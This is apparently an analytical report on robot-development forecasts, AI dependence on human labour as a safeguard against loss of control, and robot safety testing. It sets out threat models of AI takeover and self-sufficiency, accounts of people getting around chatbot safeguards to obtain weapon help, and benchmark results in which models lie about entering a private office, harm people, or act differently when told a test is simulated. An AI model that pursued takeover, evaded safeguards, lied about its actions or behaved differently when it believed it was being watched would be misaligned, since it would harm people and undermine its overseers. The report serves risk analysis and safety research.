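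The record is a good reason to discount announcements by companies that sell robots, but a weaker reason to expect that capable robots are decades away or will never come. Self-driving cars arrived late and at first in only a few places, such as the part of Phoenix where Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but they then spread. Software, by contrast, has often advanced sooner than forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, AI researchers in 2022 expected that AI would not write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it was doing so by 2024 at the latest. Robots controlled by general models partly resemble both cases, and much of the disagreement about when they will arrive is about which case is the better guide.

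The shortage of physical data favours the slower history. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 750 million hours, or 85,000 years, to read that much text. No collection of robot recordings is close to that long. If all 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 recorded eight hours of useful work every day, they would need about 16 years to record as many hours.

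The comparison is rough because an hour of robot data isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but it shows how much the size of the fleet matters. The 1.2 million robots that Bank of America expects companies to ship in 2030 could record the same number of hours in under three months. However, companies need useful robots to sell that many, and they may need the data to make the robots useful. Simulators, video and better general models are all attempts to make robots useful without first collecting data from a large fleet.

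Tests also take time to run, however fast the designer thinks. By the 3/n rule, showing that a machine fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours requires about 30,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. One machine would need more than three years. A hundred machines could do it in under two weeks, if the company could afford to build them before knowing whether the design was safe.

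### How much faster design speeds up the whole cycle

Most of the evidence that language models can do hardware planning concerns design, which is only part of each round of development. Let f be the share of a development cycle that design takes, and let AI make design s times faster. The whole cycle then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a ten-week cycle consists of three weeks of design and seven weeks of waiting for parts, assembly and testing, so f is 0.3. If design becomes 20 times faster, it takes about a day, but the cycle still lasts 7.15 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.4. Instant design would raise the speed-up only to 1.43.

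| Share of the cycle spent on design (f) | Speed-up if design is 20 times faster | Speed-up if design is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 |

The value of f varies widely between machines. If a human engineer would need 16 hours to design a typical RoboBuilder robot, which takes about two hours to build and test, f is about 0.9 and faster design would greatly shorten the project. For a machine with custom castings that take two months to arrive, f may be 0.1. Experiments with kits can therefore lead to overestimates of how much language models would speed up the robot industry.

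As design gets faster, f also shrinks. If OpenAI's device for talking to Codex took one week to design and four to produce, f was already 0.2, and speeding up design further could shorten such a cycle by at most a fifth.

The formula covers one cycle, and most projects need several. A better simulator mainly reduces the number of cycles, because more faults appear before anyone orders parts. If it cut physical builds from four to two, and each cycle also ran 1.4 times faster, the project would finish 2.8 times faster. RoboBuilder's corrected simulator made a larger difference than that, but people had to test real robots to correct it, and someone would have to repeat that work for a new kind of machine.

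Building several designs at once has a similar effect. Suppose each design has a one in three chance of working. A team that builds one per cycle needs three cycles on average. If it builds four different designs in every cycle, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.80

and it needs about 1.25 cycles. With each cycle 1.4 times faster, the project finishes about 3.4 times sooner, at the cost of building five machines on average where three would have done. Cheap design makes this practical, since a model can produce four designs almost as easily as one.

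The benefit of having several designs disappears if they all fail for the same reason. Four robots that depend on the same wrong friction value will all slip. A team gains more from designs that use different mechanisms. Many agents in RoboBuilder stuck to their first concept, and agents like these would have to be told to produce different designs.

The largest gains would come from speeding up the rest of the cycle, 1 − f. If robots assembled the prototypes and agents ran the tests overnight, the seven weeks in the example might shrink to two or three. Binder's estimate and the second stage of Davidson and Hadshar's depend on such automation, and neither requires a new robot design. Evidence that machines can assemble and repair things should therefore change a forecast of embodied AI much more than evidence that models design well, which should change it only slightly.

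### Results that should change a forecast

A result is informative only if one side expected it more than the other. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast view a 30 per cent chance, then sees a result that is four times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63 per cent. A video of a humanoid dancing should hardly change the estimate, because sceptics can easily explain rehearsed movement.

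If a robot completed all 59 steps of the e-bike drive assembly in LABIT without help, several times in a row, that would be strong evidence for the fast view. The evidence would be stronger if a general model had written the robot's program from the assembly instructions in a day, and stronger still if the parts lay loose in a box. If most first builds of new designs made from ordinary catalogue parts worked without expert repair, that would show that RoboBuilder's results extend beyond kits.

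Company records could be as useful as benchmarks. A robot maker that used language models throughout could publish the time from the first specification to a tested prototype, for comparable machines over several years. If that time halved, either something other than design must have become faster or design must have taken up a larger share of the time than sceptics think. Repeat orders from warehouses and factories would show that customers had found humanoids worth their price. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a fourfold rise by 2030 reasonable minimums without a surge in demand. Much faster growth would therefore suggest that manufacturers expect a surge.

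Continued gains in simulation without matching gains on real robot arms would favour the slow view. So would robot models that still needed new demonstrations for every machine and job, or fleets of humanoids that relied on remote human operators. If shipments for 2026 are far below 90,000, forecasters should also lower their estimates for 2030, though they should consider whether the shortfall came from a lack of gearboxes or a lack of customers.

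Some forecasting questions will resolve without providing much evidence of what robots can do. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45 per cent the previous October. Price is already a minor obstacle, since the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. The useful evidence will be how many tasks such a robot can learn from video in an ordinary home, and how often it then does them correctly without help.

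## Whether hardware planning makes a loss of control more dangerous

As long as robots can't do most physical work, AI systems need people to run power stations, replace failed chips and repair cooling equipment. This dependence may offer some protection against a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treat such events as serious enough to need emergency plans of their own. If a language model could plan the machines that would replace those workers, the protection might disappear. The argument has three steps:

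1. An AI system that depends on people for power, chips and repair has a reason not to harm or displace them.
2. Hardware planning reduces that dependence.
3. Hardware planning therefore removes a safeguard.

The argument is that an AI system that wanted to harm people would have less reason to hold back, not that any system would want to.

### What dependence protects people from

A simple model shows how the first premise could work. Suppose an AI system would gain V by displacing people and C by continuing to work with them. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and w the chance that the system can then keep running without human help. If it has to keep running to benefit, and a failed attempt is worth nothing, displacing people pays only when

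p w V > C

If an attempt has a 50% chance of success and the prize is worth ten times as much as cooperation, w has to exceed 0.2 for the attempt to be a better bet than cooperating. At present w is close to zero, because the electricity supply would fail soon after its operators stopped coming to work.

The premise doesn't hold for every system. If a system can achieve its goal before the power fails, it gains V regardless of w. Dependence also doesn't restrain a system that overestimates w or harms people by mistake.

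A more serious gap is that a system could take control and keep people at work. It would then not have to run without them, and w would drop out of the inequality. Rulers have always needed farmers, yet they have usually taken part of the harvest by force. Dependence gives an AI system a reason to keep enough people alive and working, but not to leave them free, so it is a much better safeguard against extinction than against loss of control. Workers could still threaten to switch off the power, but only if they realised what was happening and acted together.

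### Which people an AI system would still need

The second premise is weak if it refers to design alone. A perfect design for a repair robot does not change w until somebody builds the robot, and the RoboBuilder and LABIT results show that building it still takes people.

However, planning may change which people a system needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss an AI that directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee thinks this arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people affordably, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. An AI that supplied the engineering knowledge could use unskilled workers, and any who refused would be far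 easier to replace than specialists.

Tacit knowledge limits how far this could go. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and only the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know settings and fixes that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this work, since automating it is profitable. She adds that more capable systems might work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Her second reply assumes the systems have some way to run the experiments.

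The conclusion also requires AI systems to go from depending less on people to not depending on them at all. They would not have to replace all human work from the first day, because some equipment lasts for years. Suppose a tenth of the remaining chips in a data centre fail each year. After five years, about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) would still work, and an AI system that could maintain its power supply might use that time to learn to make chips. Without power, the chips would be useless immediately. The ability to repair a power grid therefore matters earlier than the ability to build a chip factory, and dependence on people could fail as a safeguard well before AI systems could make all their own parts.

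### Self-sufficient AI as the threshold

One position is that physical independence is the threshold to watch. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. It would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out and guard against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

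Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on what people have deployed as well as what the AI could do. If an AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra notes that AI systems in that situation might struggle to build enough robots in time to save the grid, though they might find another solution.

The case for this threshold is that it is directly tied to human extinction, since AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it "would be taking themselves down with us". It is also easier to picture than "general intelligence", and it gives people something to look for, because a system trying to escape human control would probably try to depend less on people. Cotra considers self-sufficient AI possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty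 years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and she argues against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. Her position is therefore mainly about when extinction becomes possible, and only partly about when control could be lost.

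She later divided the approach to independence into stages. Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, defines them by what would happen to a sector's output if all its human workers vanished. Today's farms would produce nothing, however good their tractors are. Applied to AI production, which includes chips, chip-making equipment and power stations, the stages are:

| Stage | Effect of removing all human workers | What people could still withhold |
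|---|---|---|
| Today | Production stops | All of the output |
| Adequacy | Production continues, perhaps very slowly | Most of the output |
| Parity | Production drops, but by less than if the AI systems were removed | Often a large part of the output |
| Supremacy | Production rises | Nothing |

The last column, which is inferred from her definitions, suggests that the safeguard would weaken gradually. An AI population that could only just survive without people would still lose most of its output if it had to, so it would have a reason to cooperate if it cared about growth. That reason would disappear at supremacy, when, she writes, militaries would be fully automated and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

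Cotra expects AI research to pass through these stages before production does. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, and production could then reach the same stages mostly by deploying them widely and making enough robots. But making those robots involves most of the physical work that sceptics consider hard.

### Taking control without robots

Others think the focus on robots is misplaced because an AI system could do great harm through people. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities have decided to work together against humanity, and asks whether they could win.

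His argument starts with numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a model can run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the model for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

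or 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies did skilled work, they could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

Karnofsky compares AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers couldn't touch anything here. The attackers could pay, persuade or threaten people, or promise them a good position under the new order. People could also buy property and equipment for them. Companies might also connect AI systems to robots and weapons because doing so was useful.

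The comparison shows that bodies are not strictly necessary, but not how well an AI could manage without them. Andon Labs' agents had a company's legal and financial backing and hired people only for ordinary jobs, so this is weak evidence that people would help with something harmful. Karnofsky's calculation gives the number of copies but not what they could do, and it depends on the copies cooperating with each other.

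*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 reply to RAND from the Existential Risk Observatory, adds that an AI would need to kill far fewer people to take control than to cause extinction. In its example, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.013 per cent of the Dutch population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked over its next steps.

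The example supports the claim about numbers, but it is weak evidence that physical force is unnecessary. German troops had already invaded, and the bombing worked because more bombing could follow. Germany then occupied the country with soldiers and police, while Dutch officials and workers largely stayed in their jobs. A comparable AI takeover would need some credible means of force, though people might operate much of it.

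If this position is right, a takeover does not depend on hardware planning. Hardware planning could still add to the danger by letting an AI tell the people who work for it how to build machines they could not have designed themselves.

### Slow factories and the difficulty of killing everyone

The third position is that physical power is slow to build, easy to see and stays under human control, which leaves time to respond. RAND's 2025 report on extinction risk supports part of this position. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

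They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand who might be enough to rebuild the species. The team still thought engineered diseases could plausibly cause extinction if an AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. Heating the planet enough to kill everyone would take a few hundred megatons of very strong greenhouse gases. Industry could make that much, since it makes more plastic than that every year, but doing so without anyone objecting would be extremely difficult.

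Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the intent to do so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while concealing its purpose, and the ability to keep operating without human support. He calls each scenario "immensely challenging" but does not rule out that someone could build an AI with all four.

Two of these requirements concern dependence on people. In the disease scenario, RAND's report says an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down" while isolated communities were still alive. This agrees with Cotra's claim that AI would have to become self-sufficient before humans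 went extinct, though Vermeer is much more doubtful than Cotra about the danger.

Lee provides better evidence that physical growth is slow. He once visited a university where Starship's wheeled food-delivery robots already worked well, and he expected them to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, possibly because of repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to at least 100 million that are affordable and easy to repair.

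A rough calculation gives similar dates. If production doubled every year from the 2025 figure of 16,000 humanoids and none wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2037. If production doubled every six months, as it has recently, the date would be 2032. Both calculations assume that the robots are good enough to be worth making in such numbers, and in both cases anyone could see the growth for several years beforehand.

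This position is a stronger argument against sudden extinction than against a takeover that leaves people alive. RAND deliberately considered only extinction, excluding lesser catastrophes and the collapse of society. Its findings therefore do not address the Existential Risk Observatory's point that an AI could gain control first.

### How few people would be enough

The three positions disagree partly because they concern different outcomes. An AI that killed everyone would need machines that can run an industrial economy to survive afterwards. To take control, it might need only enough physical force to make resistance seem hopeless and enough cooperative people to keep the economy running.

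The number of people that AI systems need is therefore important. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions, and in her discussion with Lee she says that a drop to thousands or hundreds would change the danger. At that point, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough. Suppose each worker has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of refusing and alerting others. The chance that none of them does is

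0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of workers. It is about 90 per cent for a hundred workers, 37 per cent for a thousand and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. Real workers influence one another, and many may not know what their work is for, so these figures show only how strongly the risk depends on n.

Lee doubts that the number could drop to thousands, because the work is too scattered. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, up a particular telephone pole or in a particular crawl space when the machine there gets stuck. Even if robots did 99 per cent of every job, people would have to be near each of those places to do the rest. Robots that could repair other robots in remote places would weaken this objection more than better robot designs would.

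Both numbers are guesses. Cotra wants somebody to map all of AI production, including mines, power stations and chip factories, and record which tasks people still do. Repeating this every year or two would show whether the number of those tasks was dropping. Such a map would be more informative than a benchmark of robot design, because design skill affects the number of tasks only when somebody builds and installs the machines.

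Cotra suggests that, instead of relying on humanoid robots, very intelligent systems might direct people and laboratory robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. That would make forecasts based on humanoid production irrelevant. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably develop something like this eventually, but that it could take decades. There is little evidence so far to judge by.

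### Growth that everyone can see

Robot factories take months or years to build and need large supplies of gearboxes, so suppliers and governments would have a good chance of noticing if AI systems began to acquire them for purposes nobody had approved.

However, people could watch robot manufacturing grow without recognising the danger. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper with the same lead author as the extinction report, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots sold for ordinary uses under an attacker's control. The attacker could be a hostile state or an AI system that had escaped control. The years spent building the robots would give no warning, because everyone would have wanted them built. This weakens the third position considerably, because control of the finished robots can change hands very quickly even when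 manufacturing is slow and public.

Cotra also expects a confusing period in which AI systems do most of the research, many robots are at work and nobody knows how much still depends on the remaining people. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly switch from obeying to fighting once they think they can win. The number of factories alone is therefore a poor warning sign. People could better estimate how much time they would have from records of who can update a fleet's software and whether its owners can still stop the robots when the network fails.

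### Handing over the work for profit

The most important disagreement is over whether people would willingly hand over physical work to AI, because an AI whose owners give it robots doesn't have to obtain them another way. Karnofsky regards a willing handover as the default. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

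Lee is less sure about the profits. Replacing the workers in a chip factory saves their wages, but he doubts that it would make the machines run much faster, and he suspects that most routine tasks there are already automated. Cotra answers that the gain comes from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, points out that a shortage of trained workers is a common obstacle to new chip factories in the United States. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks that what is scarce may be expertise that is hard to pass on.

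Lee also expects robots and people to complement each other for a long time. Bolting a simple robot to the floor and paying a person to bring it parts is often cheaper than buying a humanoid that does both. Companies would therefore automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and stop, because automating the rest would cost more than it saved. If he is right, ordinary commercial pressure would preserve some dependence on people without anyone intending it as a safeguard. That dependence could disappear if cheap, reliable humanoids arrived, even with poor hands, since Lee thinks people could redesign equipment around them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

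Lee would therefore change his mind if large numbers of humanoids began to take over whole jobs, while Cotra would lengthen her forecast if automation of every kind stopped spreading through chip and power production. Both developments depend on what companies do with machines, so a model that designs better robots would affect them only by making the machines cheaper or more useful.

Companies could hand control to AI systems for profit without any hostile act. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* distinguishes a sudden "rogue AI" event from gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence. AI's dependence on people offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because companies are paying to remove that dependence.

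### What the safety frameworks count as dangerous

Developers' safety frameworks list the capabilities that should trigger stronger precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and listed long-range autonomy and self-replication as subjects for further research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. Neither framework had a separate category for hardware design or robotics.

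Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but again none for robotics. Its replacement, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review. This format could cover a model's access to machines without a separate threshold. These documents change often. Anthropic issued four versions between February and May 2026, one of which revised a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and a fifth took effect in July.

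The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of researchers wrote with the backing of many governments, has separate sections on loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none on robotics.

The frameworks can defensibly leave out hardware design while people still have to build and maintain the machines. A model that can design a robot arm adds much less to the danger than one that can break into the computers of a company that owns thousands of them, and the frameworks already cover cyberattacks. The case for a separate hardware design category would be stronger if robots could repair power equipment and one another. Vermeer and colleagues come closer to treating the subject as dangerous now. One of their policy options would bar artificial general intelligence from creating or downloading robot controllers without direct human authorisation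 and supervision.

A good measure for a hardware threshold would be how long a data centre and its power supply could keep running with no one on site, and how many people elsewhere would still have to work to support them. Scores for designing robots would be a poor measure, since a model could do very well while AI systems depended on people as much as before.

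## Misuse, unsafe behaviour in machines, and safeguards

A language model can contribute to physical harm while under human control. It can follow instructions from someone who wants a weapon, design a machine with a fault that nobody catches, or misjudge the surroundings of a robot arm it is moving. These harms are possible even while people still do most of the building.

### Help for people who want weapons

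An armed drone and a delivery robot need many of the same components, including motors, a battery, a controller and steering code, so a model that can plan one can help with the other. The main worry is that a model could help people build a weapon when they lack the skills to do it themselves.

The best-documented case involves a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons and whose members were not beginners. According to a threat report from Anthropic, quoted at length in PJ Media's *America Built the AI Engine. Our Enemies Are Using It Against Us* (2026), the group used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. It hid the purpose of the work and split it across sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic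 banned the accounts and found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into use, but the group had already made simulation tools that would run without Claude.

The case shows that weapon builders find a model useful, but not how much it advanced their work. They already had a weapons programme, and Claude mainly contributed software.

Matt Smith, a reporter with no engineering background, is closer to the kind of person people worry about. He spent 11 months trying to build a fully autonomous drone with only chatbots to guide him, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026). The chatbots gave him a parts list and coached him through assembly and programming. Mother Jones says that whether he succeeded matters less than who else is asking. But measuring uplift would require knowing how well the drone worked and how far similar people would have got with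 manuals and online videos.

Official testers have mostly measured what models will write. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as ordinary users and got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that all four produced attack plans in under 12 hours. Two plans targeted the electricity grid, one of them with a drone, though these two contained some errors. Kevin Walsh, who directs the office's technology audits, said that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user, but he expects AI agents to do more of this kind of work.

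Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed its safety test. The test is strict, since a model fails if it gives even one complete answer about a mass-casualty subject. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it".

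Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of how much language models help unskilled people build dangerous hardware. The nearest equivalent is Project Fetch, an experiment with a robot dog, but its few participants programmed a finished robot rather than building one. Researchers could run a safer and more informative trial by asking novices to build a harmless machine of similar difficulty, such as a small aircraft that follows a coloured ball.

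Evidence from biology is a reason to be careful about predicting the result. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with language models scored 28 per cent on written questions about virology experiments, while experts scored 22 per cent. But when Active Site, an American non-profit, gave 153 people with little experience real laboratory work, four of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet. The trial appeared in February 2026, so it tested models that are now old. Hardware may also be easier for novices, because a drone that flips over on take-off reveals a fault immediately, whereas a failed cell culture may give no clue.

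### How far parts, skill and testing hold people back

A person with a good design still has to build it and find out why the first version fails. A third of the RoboBuilder designs that passed in simulation failed when built. Someone building a weapon in secret has few people to ask for help, and each test may attract attention.

How much the practical difficulty of building a device protects the public depends on who already has which skills. Suppose 10,000 people want to make a dangerous device, one in ten could design it, and one in ten could build and test it. If the two skills are independent, 100 people could do both. A model that gives the design to anyone who asks would raise that number to 1,000, although nine in ten would still fail. But if the same people have both skills, 1,000 could already make the device and the model would add nobody. The real situation is probably between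 these cases, since people who build machines usually know something about designing them, but a model could still increase the number who succeed several times over.

A drone's software may matter more than its design, because shops already sell good drones. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a test of whether models can program a commercial drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and tested 15 models on simulated versions. It compared their programs with ones its own staff had written with the help of coding agents.

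The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat those programs on four parts in at least one of ten attempts, but its average result did so on only three. No model came close on the remaining part, turning video of the office into an accurate map. When Andon Labs let Fable 5 fly the real drone, it followed people well but mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it. Anthropic expects models to complete the whole task soon after one learns to make the map. The tests used slow drones in a single office, so they provide little evidence about crowds or open ground. They suggest, however, that restricting help with hardware design alone would leave an easier route to misuse.

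### Who answers for a faulty design

Most people who ask a model for a machine want something ordinary, such as a cart that carries boxes around a building. If a language model designs the cart and the cart hits someone, courts will first consider whether the company that made or sold the cart is liable.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and show that it meets safety requirements. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, manufacturers can do this themselves for most products, and an outside body has to check only six high-risk categories. These include machine-learning safety components whose behaviour partly or fully evolves by itself, and machines with such systems built in.

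Those two categories depend on what is in the machine, not on who designed it. If a language model designed a cart's body, circuits and code, but an ordinary distance sensor stopped the cart when someone stepped in front, the cart would normally need no outside check. The manufacturer could even use the same model to draft the risk assessment. If the model had overestimated the floor's grip when designing the brakes, it might repeat the mistake when checking them. Measuring the grip or having a second engineer check the brakes would be a better safeguard than asking the same model again.

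If the cart instead uses AI to detect people, both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act could apply. The Digital Omnibus, a law that EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, reduces this overlap. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* explains that AI requirements for machinery should now come through additional rules, called delegated acts, under the Machinery Regulation. Intertek is right that the January date has not moved, though it sells testing services and so gains from telling manufacturers to prepare. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, says that until official standards appear, manufacturers still have to assess risks using current technical standards and, to avoid liability, the state of scientific knowledge.

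Festo, which makes industrial equipment, notes that the new rules place duties on importers, distributors and people who modify machines, as well as on the original manufacturer. A warehouse operator that uses a model to rewrite a robot's control code could take on a manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard.

Compensation comes under a separate law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. A company that has someone else design a product still counts as its manufacturer under the directive, so a company that sells the cart can't avoid liability by blaming the model.

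It is less clear whether the injured person could also claim against the model's developer. The directive treats as products both software and digital manufacturing files, which contain the instructions a machine such as a 3D printer needs to make an object. A developer could argue that it supplied a general tool and that the user produced the file. Courts have not had time to decide this. The directive would usually not cover a hobbyist who builds a robot at home and never sells it, so a neighbour injured by the robot would have to rely on national negligence law.

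### Claude in text and in a simulated robot

A well-built machine can still do harm if the model controlling it misunderstands what is happening. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested for this with the five latest generally available Claude models. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two did the work through its fellowship programme.

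The researchers presented each of six everyday situations in two ways. In one, the model answered a hypothetical question in text. In the other, it controlled a simulated robot and had to work out its surroundings for itself. Comparing the two shows whether good answers in text lead to good behaviour in a robot.

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but behaved much less safely when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

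Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the unsafe behaviour to models failing to understand their environment. A written question that mentions a toddler and a knife gives the model the relevant facts, but a robot has to recognise the child, identify the object in its gripper and connect the two before any rule about knives and children can help.

A robot may enter the wrong room because it misread the scene, but that can't explain the denials. A model that suspects the mistake and denies it is being dishonest. This could hide other failures, since an operator might rely on the robot's own account after an accident. Older models also had trouble with privacy. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, from 2025, reports that some put finishing a task ahead of a privacy request in up to 86 per cent of cases.

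The researchers built the situations to expose failures, and they warn that the results do not reflect real-world rates. If someone repeated the knife simulation many times, Haiku 5.5's failure rate would probably fall between about 22 and 40 per cent. That range does not measure how often a household robot would hand a child a knife, which depends on how often such a situation arises and what other protections the robot has.

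Ordinary safety scores would not have predicted the result. In Anthropic's text tests, Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71 per cent of harmful requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). But those tests measure whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm, and a robot can also cause harm while carrying out a harmless task.

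### Robot arms and dangerous instructions

RoboHarm, a benchmark that the company Robocurve published in September 2026, uses real robot arms and openly dangerous instructions. Three models each controlled a pair of arms in five tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Each model tried every task 20 times. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives the results:

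| Model | Trials | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Fable 5.1 refused only in the task with the doll. The word for a violent act or the humanlike target may have prompted the refusals, but Robocurve cannot tell which mattered because no other task had either. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out that MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model, cannot refuse in words. Its few completions reflect poor skill rather than caution. Robocurve also used only one wording for each instruction, so a different wording might have produced more or fewer refusals.

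A model that sees more accurately should make fewer mistakes like Haiku 5.5's with the knife, but a more skilful model that still obeys dangerous instructions will carry out more of them. GPT-6 Astra completed 62 per cent of the tasks it attempted, compared with about 43 per cent for Fable 5.1.

### Testing models with a body

The most direct response to these results is to test models in robots as well as in text before companies let them control machines. A November 2025 study that Lindahl (2025) describes had already given reason for such tests. Every model failed, and the models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane.

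The main objection is that models may behave better when they know a test is not real. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave five models control of a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the door in 21 of 30 runs, while three newer models never shot anyone. A Romanian news report, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), says that in a scene where a man was beating a worker, GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in seven of ten runs when its instructions mentioned only the delivery, but in one of ten when they said it was in a simulation. Ten runs is a small sample, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance alone. If models learn to recognise simulations without being told, simulated tests could make them look safer than they are.

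Real robots avoid some of this problem. When Fable 5.1 refused to stab the doll, it said it was unwilling to have "a real robot" make the movement. But real tests are slow and expensive, and Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for robot safety, note that researchers can't ethically stage many dangerous situations. For example, they can't put a toddler within reach of a knife to see how a robot treats the child. Researchers could use simulations to search for failures across thousands of scenes, then repeat the worst ones with real robots and props.

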